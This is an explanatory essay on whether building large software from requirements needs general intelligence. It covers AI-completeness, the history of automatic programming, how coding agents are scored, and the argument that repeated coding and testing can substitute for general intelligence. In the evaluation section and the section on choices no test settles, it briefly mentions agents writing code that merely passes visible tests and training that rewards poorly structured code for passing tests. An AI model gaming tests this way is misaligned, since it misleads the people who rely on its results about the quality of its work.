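# Is building large software from requirements an AI-complete problem?

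## What "AI-complete" means and what the software task includes

Researchers call a problem AI-complete when they believe a full solution would require, and amount to, general human-level intelligence. The term dates from the 1980s, when they applied it mainly to vision and understanding ordinary language. Companies now give whole programming jobs to language models, so whether the term also fits building large software has become a practical question. That task starts with a statement of what people want and ends with a working product, or a new feature of one, that others can maintain.

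There are roughly three views on whether building large software from requirements needs general intelligence. The generality view is that it does. The iteration view is that repeated coding, testing and repair can substitute for general intelligence. The two-part view is that deciding what to build needs general intelligence, but turning a precise description into code does not. People disagree partly about software and partly about the meaning of "AI-complete", which is less precise than its mathematical appearance suggests.

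### The analogy with NP-completeness

The term "AI-complete" is modeled on "NP-complete", from computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory solving problems takes. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For example, a school timetable without clashes may be hard to find, but anyone can check a finished one quickly. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes the NP-complete problems as, loosely speaking, the hardest in NP. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

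Complexity theorists establish such results with reductions. *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (2018) explains that a reduction from problem B to problem A turns any instance of B into an instance of A, and turns a solution of A back into a solution of B. Anyone who can solve A can then solve B, so A is at least as hard as B. To show that a new puzzle is hard, theorists therefore start from a problem already proven hard and reduce it to the puzzle. A problem is NP-hard if every NP problem reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP.

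These statements are exact enough for programmers to implement. *Problem Reductions at Scale* (2026) describes a software library of 265 reduction rules linking 190 types of problem. Of these types, 78 can be reached from a logic problem called 3-SAT. AI-completeness has no comparable set of results.

Fanya Montalvo seems to have coined "AI-complete" in the 1980s, though Yampolskiy's 2012 conference paper *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* credits her only secondhand. Erik Mueller used the term in a 1987 dissertation on daydreaming, reasoning that solving any one AI problem would bring solutions to all the others. *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (Mallery, 1988) applied it to natural language processing, arguing that a full solution there "requires a full solution to the artificial intelligence problem".

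By 1991, the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, had an entry for *AI-complete*, which it glossed as "just too hard". Its examples were vision and natural language, which looked like separable problems, but every attempt to solve them had failed because of the context and intelligence they seemed to need. A later version of the entry repeats this observation but changes the date from 1991 to 2003. Stuart Shapiro's article in the 1992 *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence* added problem solving and knowledge representation and reasoning to the list. Shapiro wrote that vision may require general intelligence if "interpreting" an image is defined broadly enough. Likewise, a narrow version of the software task may require much less intelligence than a broad one.

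### Yampolskiy's two conditions

Yampolskiy tried to make the term as strict as its model. The paper starts from an imaginary function, the Human Oracle, which accepts a string of text, returns another, and has every cognitive ability that any human being has. A problem is AI-complete if it meets two conditions:

1. The Human Oracle can solve it.
2. Some polynomial-time procedure converts any other problem that the oracle can solve into it.

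A problem is AI-hard if some AI-complete problem reduces to it. An AI-hard problem is therefore at least as hard as that AI-complete problem, whether or not humans can solve it.

Yampolskiy's first AI-complete problem is the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that a judge cannot tell it from a person. An examiner can pose any problem that humans can solve as a question in the test and treat the solution as the expected answer. Other problems qualify by reduction. A system that answered questions at human level and kept track of earlier ones could pass the Turing test. A system that understood speech at human level could answer written questions too, once text-to-speech software had read them aloud. Chess does not qualify, because a starting position can hold only a little information and cannot encode an arbitrary question. The working test is therefore whether instances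 of a problem can encode any question, and a written request for software plainly can.

### Why the definition stays informal

This scheme is hard to reason about formally because it includes a human. Nobody has a mathematical description of everything human minds can do, so nobody can prove theorems about it as they can about NP. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) raises this objection to a related argument, which claimed to show that producing human-like behaviour by machine learning is intractable. That argument relied on the distribution of situations and behaviours that one would observe in humans, but defined it only informally. A proof that reduces a known hard problem to one involving this distribution needs a rigorous definition. Researchers could perhaps check such a reduction empirically, but that would not prove it.

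Other definitions give people a different role. Yampolskiy describes one that von Ahn and colleagues, who worked on computer security, proposed in 2003. They counted a problem as hard if some fraction of people could solve it at a given success rate, no current program could do so within a set time, and the AI community agreed that such a program would be hard to find. Yampolskiy points out that this makes hardness a matter of vote. A problem also stops counting as hard as soon as somebody writes such a program. In 2007, Shahaf and Amir proposed classifying problems by how much of the work a human and a machine each do, which is closer to how programmers and language models now share work.

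Machine translation shows how little we learn from calling a problem AI-complete. Yampolskiy still listed translation among the strong candidates for AI-completeness in 2012, and there were reasonable grounds for this. Mallery quotes a 1984 dissertation which argued that a "foolproof" system would first need a way to represent every kind of thing its texts could be about. Language models now translate ordinary text well enough for everyday use, but people still disagree about whether the models are generally intelligent. The definition gives no way to choose among three conclusions: that useful translation never required general intelligence, that the models have more of it than their critics allow, or that foolproof translation, of a contract or a poem for instance, remains unsolved.

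This history is a reason for caution about calling software AI-complete merely because current systems fail at parts of it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy research institute, observed that many prominent claims that a task was beyond AI had quickly proved false, and that it had become hard to name any such task with confidence. But those predictions were about other tasks, and whether the one about software is also wrong depends on what building software involves.

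### The trivial reduction

Yampolskiy's paper defines "Programming" as producing source code from a natural-language description so that the code satisfies all of the description's requirements, implicit as well as explicit. Its example is a student assignment to write a program that plays tic-tac-toe. The assignment does not mention that the program should reply in under a minute, but students infer this from common sense.

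Programming is AI-hard by reduction from the Turing test. For any statement S in the test, one can set the assignment of writing a program that responds to S as an average human would. A system that could complete every such assignment would pass the test. Yampolskiy does not class Programming as AI-complete, because some assignments are beyond humans. The paper's example, a program that passes the Turing test, counted only because nobody had written one by 2012. A permanent example is a program that solves the halting problem, which means deciding whether any arbitrary program will ever stop. As Mallery notes in another context, no general method can do this.

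You can turn any AI problem into a programming task by putting "write a program that" in front of it. Unrestricted software engineering is therefore AI-hard by definition, and we learn very little about software engineering from this. A completeness result is informative when an easily computed translation connects two problems that look different, such as a timetable and a logic puzzle. Aaronson describes how a result becomes uninformative when the translation, or reduction, is too powerful. If we used polynomial-time reductions to pick out the hardest problems in P, the class that computers can solve in polynomial time, every problem in P would qualify, because the reduction could do all the solving itself. The software reduction, by contrast, only adds four words, so the programming task keeps all the difficulty of the original problem.

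The question concerns ordinary commercial and open-source software, such as payroll systems, databases, web browsers and booking sites. Human teams routinely deliver such software, so it seems to meet the condition that humans can solve the problem. Yampolskiy's oracle still fits this work poorly, because it receives one string and returns one string, whereas customers often discover what they want only when they see a draft. Yampolskiy also limits the computer's help to converting inputs and outputs, since a person with a computer is more capable than a person without one. Taken strictly, that would forbid programmers to compile and run the program, which all teams building large software do.

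It is much less clear whether every AI problem can be converted into ordinary software work. Customers don't ask a payroll company to answer arbitrary questions as a person would. But payroll software incorporates tax law, and a hospital system incorporates a good deal of knowledge about how wards run. How much of general intelligence such software requires is an empirical question, and the formal definition doesn't help settle it.

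People who call software AI-complete may also mean different things. The mildest claim is that the work needs broad knowledge of programming and of whatever the software is for. This could well be true without being much of an obstacle, since language models have learned a great deal from text.

A stronger claim is that the work needs general judgement, meaning the ability to make sound choices where no available test gives the answer. Some authors call this taste. Examples include deciding which of two features to drop when time runs short and judging whether a quick repair will cause trouble in a year. If this claim is right, more rounds of testing will not help with these decisions.

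The strongest claim is that a system able to do all software work could do any job at a computer, either by writing a program for the job or by applying the same abilities to it directly. This claim is closest to the original sense of "complete" and has the largest economic consequences. It does not follow from the claims about knowledge and judgement. Good judgement about databases might carry over poorly to film editing or negotiating a lease. Evidence that agents lack judgement in software would not show that acquiring it would give them everything else that other jobs require.

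### From a request to a maintained product

Requirements describe what users or customers want, usually incompletely and in ordinary language. For example, a medical clinic might ask for a website where patients can book appointments. This request leaves out what happens when two patients choose the same slot, how late a patient may cancel, and whether the receptionists will keep using their existing calendar. A specification describes the program's behaviour precisely enough to check the program against it. The clinic's specification might include a rule that when two requests for a slot arrive, the system confirms the one it recorded first and offers the other patient the next three free times.

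Getting from requirements to a specification is difficult partly because customers do not know everything they want, or cannot put it into words. Mallery described the same problem in building the expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules drawn from human specialists. The specialists could rarely state the whole theory that guided their work, so engineers had to record them solving problems, or build an incomplete system and study its failures. Mallery also noted that anyone who translates ordinary language into a formal one must commit to a single narrow reading, and tends to base it on their own experience instead of the speaker's. A developer who writes software for a reception desk without having worked at one is likely to do the same.

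In a small test, *Problem Reductions at Scale* measured how well an AI agent could turn a plain-language request into a formal problem and solve it. The request described a known mathematical problem called Maximum Cut: divide the points of a network into two groups so that the links between the groups have the greatest total weight. The agent had to recognise the problem, choose a reduction, choose a solver and write the connecting code. Working alone, it fell short of the best of four comparison results on 3 of 10 instances, once by 19.1%. When it could consult the library of reductions, it picked the right reduction every time, but it still had to recognise the problem itself. Unlike the clinic's website, Maximum Cut also has a numerical score that anyone can compute.

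Once a team has some specification, it chooses a design, writes the code, tests and reviews it, and releases the product. The team then maintains the product, sometimes for years, as users report faults, the law on medical records changes, or the clinic opens a second branch. The code lives in a repository, which holds all of a project's files and their history, and each change has to fit with earlier developers' work. This work is open-ended, meaning that the task description leaves important choices to whoever does it, including what counts as finished.

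### How coding agents work and how evaluators score them

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits files, runs programs and tests, and repeats until it judges the work done. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, supplies the rest, and the two run in a loop:

1. The scaffold gives the model the task, some instructions and a list of tools, such as commands for searching the repository or running a program.
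2. The model's output names a tool and what to do with it.
3. The scaffold carries out the command and adds the result, perhaps an error message, to the model's input.
4. The model produces its next output in the light of that result, and the cycle continues until the model reports that it has finished or the budget runs out.

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on long jobs scaffolds also summarise earlier steps or keep notes in files. Some scaffolds run several agents together. The loop works best on easy-to-verify tasks, where the agent can check its own result easily and reliably as it works. For example, a crash produces an error message that the agent can read, but no error message appears when a booking page confuses elderly patients.

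Evaluators commonly score agents with hidden tests, which are automatic checks that the agent never sees while working. Typically, the evaluator undoes a real change from a project's history, asks the agent to make an equivalent change, and runs the tests on the result. The tests are hidden because an agent that can read a test can write code that does little except pass it. Even so, tests only sample a program's behaviour. Mallery argued that anyone who checks outputs against known results is extrapolating from past performance unless they try every possible input. Hidden tests also seldom measure how easily the next developer could change the code.

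How evaluators combine results can greatly change an agent's score. If an agent has a 95% chance of meeting each of a product's 20 requirements, independently of the others, it meets 95% of them on average. Its complete-delivery rate, the share of tasks in which it meets every requirement, is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%.

Another common measure is the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR introduced in 2025. It is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%. Evaluators time skilled people on a range of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve of roughly this form:

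P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. A stricter standard often shortens the horizon a lot. If β is 0.6, for example, the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% one. The horizon measures how long a task would take a person, and the model may take much less time or more. It also depends on the choice of tasks. Evaluators need tasks that they can score consistently, so a model with a one-day horizon on those tasks may not do as well on a day of open-ended work.

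## The case that the work requires general intelligence

The generality view is older than language models. Most of its premises come from the 1980s, when researchers were trying to build "automatic programming" systems that would turn a user's description into a working program. Several of them came to think that knowing how to program was the smaller part of the problem. No single author seems to have set out the whole argument, but it runs roughly like this:

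1. The requirements for a large piece of software cannot be complete when the work starts.
2. Whoever fills the gaps needs knowledge of the users' field.
3. Some choices about scope, structure and upkeep have no test to settle them, so they take judgement.
4. The knowledge and the choices can come from any field in which people use software.

If all four hold, a system that reliably turned requirements into maintained software would need human-level knowledge and judgement in every such field, which proponents regard as general intelligence.

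### What one short request leaves open

Suppose a company sells online language lessons by monthly or annual subscription, and a manager asks a developer to "let customers pause their subscription". The table lists some of the decisions behind this simple-sounding request, sorted by whether and where the developer could find an answer. Some answers already exist in the code, the law or a supplier's documentation. For others, the developer has to ask someone at the company. The rest have no authoritative answer, at least not when the developer needs one.

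| Area | Could look up | Could ask | Must judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | How the payment provider's system suspends a charge | Whether customers get credit for days they have already paid for | Which odd combinations, such as a pause during a refund dispute, deserve their own code |
| Legal | Whether the law requires a reminder before charges restart | Whether the company's lawyers will change the terms for existing customers | Whether offering a pause to someone who is trying to cancel is helpful or obstructive |
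| Data | Which parts of the program assume that every customer is either active or cancelled | Whether the finance staff count paused customers as subscribers | Whether to record a pause as a third status or as a pair of dates |
| Interface | The layout and wording that the site already uses | Whether paused customers can still open old lessons | How much to explain before the explanation puts people off |
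| Support | What support staff can already change on an account | Whether staff may backdate a pause for a customer who was ill | Which rare requests to automate and which to leave to staff |

The columns overlap. The manager could choose between a third status and a pair of dates, but probably doesn't know the consequences of either, so the developer would in effect be choosing. Deciding which questions are worth the manager's time also takes judgement. *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering* (Gu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a website for an academic. A developer can include a list of publications without asking, but should ask before adding the person's grade average.

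Some gaps are easy to miss. The manager mentioned pausing but said nothing about resuming. Gu and colleagues describe a real example from astropy, a software library for astronomers. A user asked for a way to load data from a new type of file. Developers who add a file type normally support both reading and writing it, but the models that attempted the task added only reading.

### Why requirements start out incomplete

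In 1988 two researchers on MIT's Programmer's Apprentice project published a list of six myths about automatic programming, which Rich and Waters (1992) restated in *Approaches to Automatic Programming*. They were criticizing what they called the "cocktail party" description of the field, in which a user writes a brief requirement, a system that knows only about programming produces an efficient program, and nobody needs to program any more. The myths are that such a system needs no knowledge of the user's field, that one system can serve end users in every field with no human help, that requirements can be complete, that programming proceeds in one direction from requirement to program, that programming will disappear, and that large programming projects, at least, will disappear.

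Rich and Waters illustrated incomplete requirements with a cash machine. It is easy to say that a customer inserts a card, enters a password, chooses an account and an amount, and takes the money. But this leaves open the layout of every screen and printout. Checking the password raises more questions, such as how to protect stored passwords from fraud inside the bank and what to do about tampered cards. A complete requirement would also list every possible error in the customer's input, the machine, the bank's central computer and the lines between them, with the right response to each. The bank also wants a program that is fast, easy to modify and not too expensive, and it has to make trade-offs among these aims.

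The requirements for tiny programs can have gaps too. Rich and Waters describe a function that reads text and returns the base-eight number written there, or −1 if there is none. The description does not mention minus signs. If the text may contain negative numbers, a result of −1 could mean either that the text contains −1 or that it contains no base-eight number.

They compared requirements with contracts, which also cannot cover everything and work only when both sides make a good-faith effort. A developer who followed only the letter of the manager's request could deliver a pause that never ends. Good faith also includes giving advice. Users want to know, for example, if slightly relaxing the requirement would allow a much more efficient program. The developer in the example might point out that a pause starting on the next billing date is far simpler than one starting on any day.

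In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Fred Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, argued that even a careful customer could not close the gaps in advance. He held that clients usually do not know which questions they must answer, and that even with an engineer's help, a client could not specify a modern product completely and correctly before building and trying some versions of it. The manager might learn only from a trial version that customers forget they have paused and complain when charges restart.

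Recent benchmarks are based on the same premise. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) tests agents on building whole repositories from scratch, where a missing requirement can affect the architecture and public interfaces. In a small repair, it usually affects only local behaviour. *SWE-Clar* (2026) lets agents question a simulated client before they start building. The client answers from a complete set of requirements, which Brooks thought a real client could not have.

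This premise has the best support of the four, and people who hold the other two views can accept it. By itself it implies little about intelligence, because an incomplete requirement would not be much of an obstacle if anyone could fill the gaps by asking a few obvious questions.

### Why filling the gaps takes knowledge of the field

Barstow (1984), in *A Perspective on Automatic Programming*, studied programs that interpret oil-well logs, the measurements that instruments record as a crew pulls them up a borehole. Geologists use these logs to estimate, for example, how much of the rock's pore space holds water instead of oil or gas. The programs were 50 to 200 pages long and were mostly written by experienced log interpreters with some training in programming. About a quarter of the calculating code carried out the central model, and the rest dealt with special situations, such as a result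 that put more than 100% water in the pores. Barstow concluded that the programs were hard to write because they drew on so much knowledge, not because their algorithms were difficult.

The effort for the pause feature would probably be split similarly. Stopping a monthly charge takes little code. Most of the work would go into handling annual plans, gift subscriptions, failed payments and people who cancel while paused.

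Barstow also traced, step by step, how an expert might write one log program. The task was to work out the proportions of several minerals and fluids in a rock. This gave seven equations with seven unknowns, which a mathematician could solve directly. A log analyst would know that two of the equations are only rough approximations, and would instead deal with the solid materials first and leave the fluids for later. That gives four reliable equations but five unknowns. Silt is essentially ground-up quartz, so the two remaining instruments respond to both in the same way, and the program can treat silt and quartz as one material until a later step. That leaves four equations and four unknowns. All of this reasoning changed the program, though it wasn't in the original problem statement.

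The example suggests that people need to know the field when they write the code as well as when they specify it. Barstow's group had built an earlier system that put all the knowledge of oil wells in the specification and none in the stage that produced the code. Barstow came to think this strict separation was a mistake. The paper expresses doubt that teams can separate specification from implementation at all unless the people on both sides know the field. This is a problem for the two-part view, which needs a fairly clean boundary between specification and implementation.

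Rich and Waters described the same thing in a company that needs a new accounting system. A manager with a basic knowledge of accounting writes a brief, vague requirement. An accounting expert turns it into a detailed one, a systems analyst turns that into a specification, and a programmer turns the specification into code. Accounting knowledge matters most at the start and programming knowledge at the end, but the change is gradual. Someone who knows nothing about programming never deals directly with someone who knows nothing about accounting. They argued that a brief description works only if the listener knows at least as much about the subject as the speaker and can fill in what the speaker left out.

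Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, asked in the title of a 1986 article whether software engineering needs to be artificially intelligent. Course notes from UT Austin quote his answer that the two fields would have to work together, or software engineers would have to reinvent AI. Simon's reason was that compilers, which translate programming languages into machine instructions, start from a formal statement, so people have to turn the informal problem into a formal one. His claim that software engineering needs some artificial intelligence is weaker than the claim that it needs general intelligence.

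Rich and Waters reasoned that if a system needs knowledge of each user's field, then a system for all users would have to be an expert in every field. *Automated Software Engineering Myth*, an Aalto University course page that summarises their 1988 article, includes fields that nobody has invented yet. Rich and Waters called such expertise superhuman and saw no sign that AI was close to it. It is superhuman only compared with a single person, since Yampolskiy's imaginary Human Oracle would have it.

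Neither Rich and Waters nor Barstow concluded that researchers had to build general intelligence first. Barstow recommended a separate system for each field. Rich and Waters described three kinds of existing research, each of which gave up either direct contact with end users, coverage of all fields, or full automation. They expected future systems to be more like vacuum cleaners than self-cleaning ovens, in that users would get much more done but still have plenty to do.

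### Choices that no test settles

Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, made a stronger claim than Barstow about what programmers know. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' own understanding, and that the code and documents are secondary. He called this understanding a theory, following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People have a theory of something in this sense when they can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

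Naur's main evidence is a story about two teams. Team A had written a compiler that worked very well. Team B wanted one for a slightly extended version of the same programming language, and obtained A's code, full documentation, written discussions of the design and personal advice. When B proposed how to add the extensions, A found that several major proposals ignored facilities that the compiler already had and the documentation discussed at length. The proposals instead relied on patches that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. A's members saw this instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without A's guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but miscellaneous additions had made it useless.

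B's patches might well have produced correct output. Naur argues that programmers can usually make a given change correctly in many ways, some of which extend the design naturally while others damage it. Similarly, the pause feature could pass the same tests on the day of release whether it used a third status or a pair of dates. Which is better depends on what the company wants next. If it introduces family plans in which one member can pause, a single status for the whole account may be a nuisance.

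According to Naur, no set of rules can capture this skill. Programmers have to see how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and he thought people could not reduce such resemblances to criteria, just as they cannot for faces, tunes or the tastes of wine. He also held that only someone who "understands the whole world" can decide which part of it matters to a program. This is probably the closest the older literature comes to a direct claim that programming needs general intelligence.

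Brooks reached a similar conclusion by dividing the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. The accidental difficulties come from expressing a program in a particular language on a particular machine. The essential ones come from specifying, designing and testing the interlocking concepts that make up the program. Much of this complexity is arbitrary, because software has to fit institutions and other systems that different people designed at different times. For example, an engineer cannot deduce a payment provider's rules for suspended charges from first principles.

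Brooks used this division to estimate how much better tools could help. If accidental work takes up a share a of all effort, removing it speeds up the job by a factor of 1/(1 − a). A tenfold gain is possible only if a is at least 0.9, and Brooks believed it was much lower. By the same arithmetic, if writing code were half of the work on the pause feature, an agent that wrote it instantly would only double the developer's speed. Mathematical proof would not remove the remaining work either, since it can show only that a program meets its specification. But Brooks was predicting productivity growth over a decade. *No Silver Bullet* gives reasons why the conceptual work is hard for people, but these do not show that only a general intelligence could do it.

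Gu and colleagues add current examples of choices that have no test. A restaurant owner's database could keep customer reviews in a separate table or as extra fields in the customer table, and the right choice depends on how the owner will use them. Large systems also involve trade-offs between speed, readability, security and ease of maintenance. A long-lived project may give up some speed to stay simple, while another may accept less readable code to save milliseconds. Users rarely mention such preferences in their requests. Training may make this worse, because developers of language models often reward code for passing tests, so correct but poorly structured code still earns a high reward.

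### The argument in the age of coding agents

In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) make the most explicit recent case that the whole job needs something close to general ability. In May 2025 they observed that models already outperformed most human engineers on narrow coding tasks, yet engineers still had to keep agents on "a very short leash". They define full automation as the point when technology companies no longer need anyone with software expertise. They argue that we will know we have reached it only when AI can take on nearly every responsibility a person could carry out at a computer. They therefore think it may come surprisingly late, after AI has taken over much of the other white-collar work.

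Part of this conclusion follows from the definition. A company needs software expertise to plan products, coordinate teams and advise executives, as well as to build software. A system might build and maintain the pause feature well for years without being able to do all of that. Erdil and colleagues are therefore describing a harder task than turning requirements into a maintained product.

They think the obstacle is a shortage of training data, not some special ingredient that AI lacks. They compare the situation in 2025 to training GPT-4 on only the text that existed in 1980, which would have been far too little regardless of computing power. They propose training models first on data from professionals doing the work, and then with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader's scores shape its later behaviour. This second stage would use simulated workplaces much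 richer than those of 2025.

The problem of choices without tests also arises in grading. It is easy to check whether a change passes a thorough set of existing tests, but much harder to grade how well an agent has followed a customer who has no full specification in mind, or whether its code will be easy to maintain. Erdil and colleagues also mention "trapdoor decisions", presumably choices that are easy to make and hard to undo. Recording pauses as a third status could be one, because changing it later means converting every customer's record.

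The three authors have a commercial interest in this diagnosis. Their company, Mechanize, builds simulated workplaces for reinforcement learning and sells them to leading AI labs. It benefits if the labs believe both that current models fall short and that better training environments would fix the problem. In its 2026 job advertisement *Software Engineer*, Mechanize still wrote that models fail at the "judgment-heavy parts" of the work. The diagnosis may still be right, but the essay supports it by analogy with earlier progress and reports no experiment.

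Gu and colleagues, most of them at universities, listed nine obstacles in March 2025:

- benchmarks that cover too few kinds of work
- poor use of programming tools
- vague specifications and awkward collaboration with people
- weak long-term planning of a program's structure
- repositories too large for a model to take in at once
- a poor grasp of how the parts of a repository fit together
- rare programming languages and specialised libraries
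- libraries that keep changing version
- problems that are difficult even for the best programmers

Vague specifications and long-term planning clearly involve judgement. So do benchmarks to some extent, since automatic tests cannot measure a clean design or a pleasant interface. Many of the other challenges look like limits of the systems of the time. For example, Gu and colleagues wrote that most AI coding systems did not use tools, but coding agents now do so routinely.

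In an interview for MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025), Alex Gu said that code completion is the easy part and "the hard part is everything else". But the paper does not claim that the rest needs general intelligence. It predicts that AI could take over most routine development while people decide what to build and how to balance difficult trade-offs, which is close to the two-part view.

### How much weight the knowledge premise still carries

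When Rich and Waters wrote, conversation in ordinary English was, in their words, "far beyond" AI. Language models have since learned from text on nearly every subject, including billing, consumer law and oil wells. A current model asked about the pause feature can list most of the questions in the table. Rich and Waters regarded a working knowledge of every field as superhuman, but it is now the part of the job at which models are least obviously worse than people.

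Models still lack local knowledge. Gu told MIT that every company's code base is "kind of different and unique", and models learn mostly from public code. No published text records how the language company's finance staff count paused customers. But this knowledge belongs mainly in the "look up" and "ask" columns, and a newly hired engineer lacks it too. An agent that searches the repository well and asks sensible questions could learn much of it.

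The argument therefore depends mostly on judgement. CodeTaste, a benchmark described by the company LogicStar, measures how closely agents' restructuring of existing code matches what the project's own developers chose to do. Leading models scored up to 70% when given a detailed plan, but below 8% when given only a general goal, or about 14% if they first wrote their own plan. The gap fits the claim that agents carry out decisions much better than they make them. It is weaker evidence that their decisions are bad, because two experienced developers with the same vague goal might also choose differently, and a choice that doesn't match the original may be just as good.

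Poor judgement about a program can also come from unfamiliarity with it rather than a lack of general intelligence. The members of Naur's team B were intelligent and had full documentation, but they proposed changes that would have ruined the design because they weren't familiar with that particular compiler. An agent that starts each job with only the repository and some notes is in a similar position, and may need better memory more than broader intelligence.

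Naur would reply that the understanding belongs to people and that no one can write it down. He compared it to recognising faces and tunes, but neural networks now do both without anyone having formulated the criteria, so being unable to state the rules for a skill no longer shows that machines cannot learn it. Simon had already argued in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) that the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems is vague, and he saw no reason to think that AI would need unknown concepts or techniques to handle ill-structured ones.

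### Needing many abilities and needing all of them

Even if judgement does remain out of reach, the premises do not show that the work requires general intelligence. For every field there may be some software that requires knowledge of it, but that does not mean any one piece of software requires knowledge of every field. The pause feature requires some knowledge of billing, law, database design and writing, but not the ability to diagnose a patient or edit a film. A system could have the many abilities the feature requires without having everything that people mean by general intelligence.

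Defenders can answer that the task is to handle whatever request comes next, in a field nobody can know in advance, so a single system that accepts all requests would need knowledge of every field. This is a fair reply, but it attributes the need for generality to the range of requests rather than to the difficulty of building software. If that range has no limit, the argument comes close to the trivial reduction from the Turing test, but the range of ordinary commercial software is limited, though very wide.

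Building software for a job also usually requires less knowledge than doing the job. In the accounting example, Rich and Waters said that the programmer does not have to know very much about accounting, only more than nothing. Developers of hospital software need to know how a ward records its patients' drugs, but not how to choose the drugs. If the required knowledge is mostly this shallow, a system could succeed at building software without being able to do the jobs of the people who use it.

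Customers can also relax their requirements. Brooks noted that in 1960 the buyer of a two-million-dollar computer might pay another $250,000 for a payroll program that fitted the company's existing procedures. By the 1980s the buyer of a $50,000 machine bought a standard package and changed the payroll procedure to suit it. The language company might accept a plain pause of one, two or three months because it is cheap and available today, and many of the questions in the table would disappear. This works less well where a regulator or a hospital sets the requirements.

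If the generality view is right and judgement is the real barrier, agents should keep failing at "must judge" decisions even when they have a full repository to search, someone to answer their questions and plenty of time to test. Rival views need not predict this. If agents instead fail less as they get more information and more attempts, they probably lacked something narrower than general intelligence.

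## The case that repeated coding and testing can substitute for it

Supporters of the iteration view can accept most of the generality view's claims about agents' judgement and still disagree about how much that judgement matters. A programmer who discovers and undoes a bad decision the same afternoon has lost an afternoon, and an agent may lose only minutes. If most mistakes in building software are this quick to find and undo, an agent with mediocre judgement and a large budget could still finish a large program.

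Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes how this works in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; "SWE" means software engineering). Greenblatt wanted to explain why recent agents had done better than expected, not to settle whether building software is AI-complete, and the explanation covers only some kinds of software work.

### How the loop works

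According to Greenblatt, agents succeed at very large tasks by working against a set of tests. The cycle goes roughly like this:

1. The agent writes a test suite, which is a collection of automatic checks on what the program should do. It may add a benchmark that measures something like speed.
2. It writes a first version of the program and runs the suite.
3. It picks a failing test or a poor score, looks for the cause and changes the code.
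4. It runs the suite again, and keeps the change if the results improve.
5. It goes back to step 3, and now and then improves the suite as well.

Several agents can also write separate test suites, so that one agent's misunderstanding does not spoil the whole project. An agent may get confused or choose badly at any point, and agents often have trouble recognising their own mistakes. But a choice that breaks something causes a test to fail, so the agent does not have to notice the mistake unaided.

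The loop works best when a good enough test suite is easy to write and takes few resources to run, when the results show what needs fixing, and when the program can improve through many small changes. Greenblatt thinks many precisely specified command-line programs meet these conditions, since an agent can read everything they print.

Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about coding agents, describes two examples from March 2026. The company Reco used an agent to rewrite JSONata, a language for querying data, in another programming language. JSONata already had a test suite, and the agent produced a first working version in 7 hours for $400. Reco then ran the old and new versions side by side for a week to confirm that they behaved identically. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, used an agent to look for ways to speed up Liquid, a 20-year-old tool for generating web pages. The agent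 ran about 120 experiments, checked its changes against 974 existing tests, and made Liquid 53% faster on its benchmarks. Willison also quotes Matt Webb, who wrote that "agents grind problems into dust" if they can keep trying for long enough.

In both examples, the agents started with the projects' existing tests. The examples show that the loop works from step 2 onwards, but not that an agent can do step 1 for a new product.

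### Why easy checking helps twice

Checks that are easy to run help developers train AI models, because reinforcement learning requires scores for a very large number of attempts. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposes as a general law that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

The same checks also help while the agent works, because it can keep trying and see whether it is making progress. Greenblatt, who admits overlooking this double benefit, had expected agents' time horizons to be about 4 times longer on easy-to-verify tasks that need no new ideas than on METR's tasks. By spring 2026 Greenblatt's estimate was about 20 times, and Greenblatt thought well over 100 times was plausible. Greenblatt tentatively put the 50% horizon on such tasks at between a month and several years as of 1 March 2026, for public models with a budget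 similar to the cost of human labour. The 90% horizon was probably much shorter.

Greenblatt sorts tasks into three kinds, to which the table adds examples.

| Kind of task | Can developers check it in training? | Can the agent check it at work? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | Yes | Yes | Rewriting a program so that its output matches the original's |
| Checkable only from outside | Yes | Not easily | Adding a feature that an evaluator scores with hidden tests |
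| Hard to check | Not easily | Not easily | Choosing a structure that will suit the next five years of changes |

Greenblatt's impression is that performance drops much more between the top two rows than between the bottom two. If so, most of the advantage comes from checking during the work rather than from training. This matters because better training could have given the models broader intelligence, and then their success would not be evidence that iteration can replace broad intelligence.

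### The arithmetic of error recovery

Suppose a task takes 500 steps, the agent makes an error in 1% of them, and any error left in the program ruins it. Without repairs, the chance of success is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. If e is the error rate per step, c is the share of errors that the agent catches and repairs, and n is the number of steps, then:

P(success) = (1 − e(1 − c))^n

| Share of errors caught and repaired | Average errors left after 500 steps | Chance of success over 500 steps | Number of steps at which success falls to 50% |
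|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.7% | 69 |
| 60% | 2 | 13% | about 170 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 61% | about 690 |
| 99% | 0.05 | 95% | about 6,900 |

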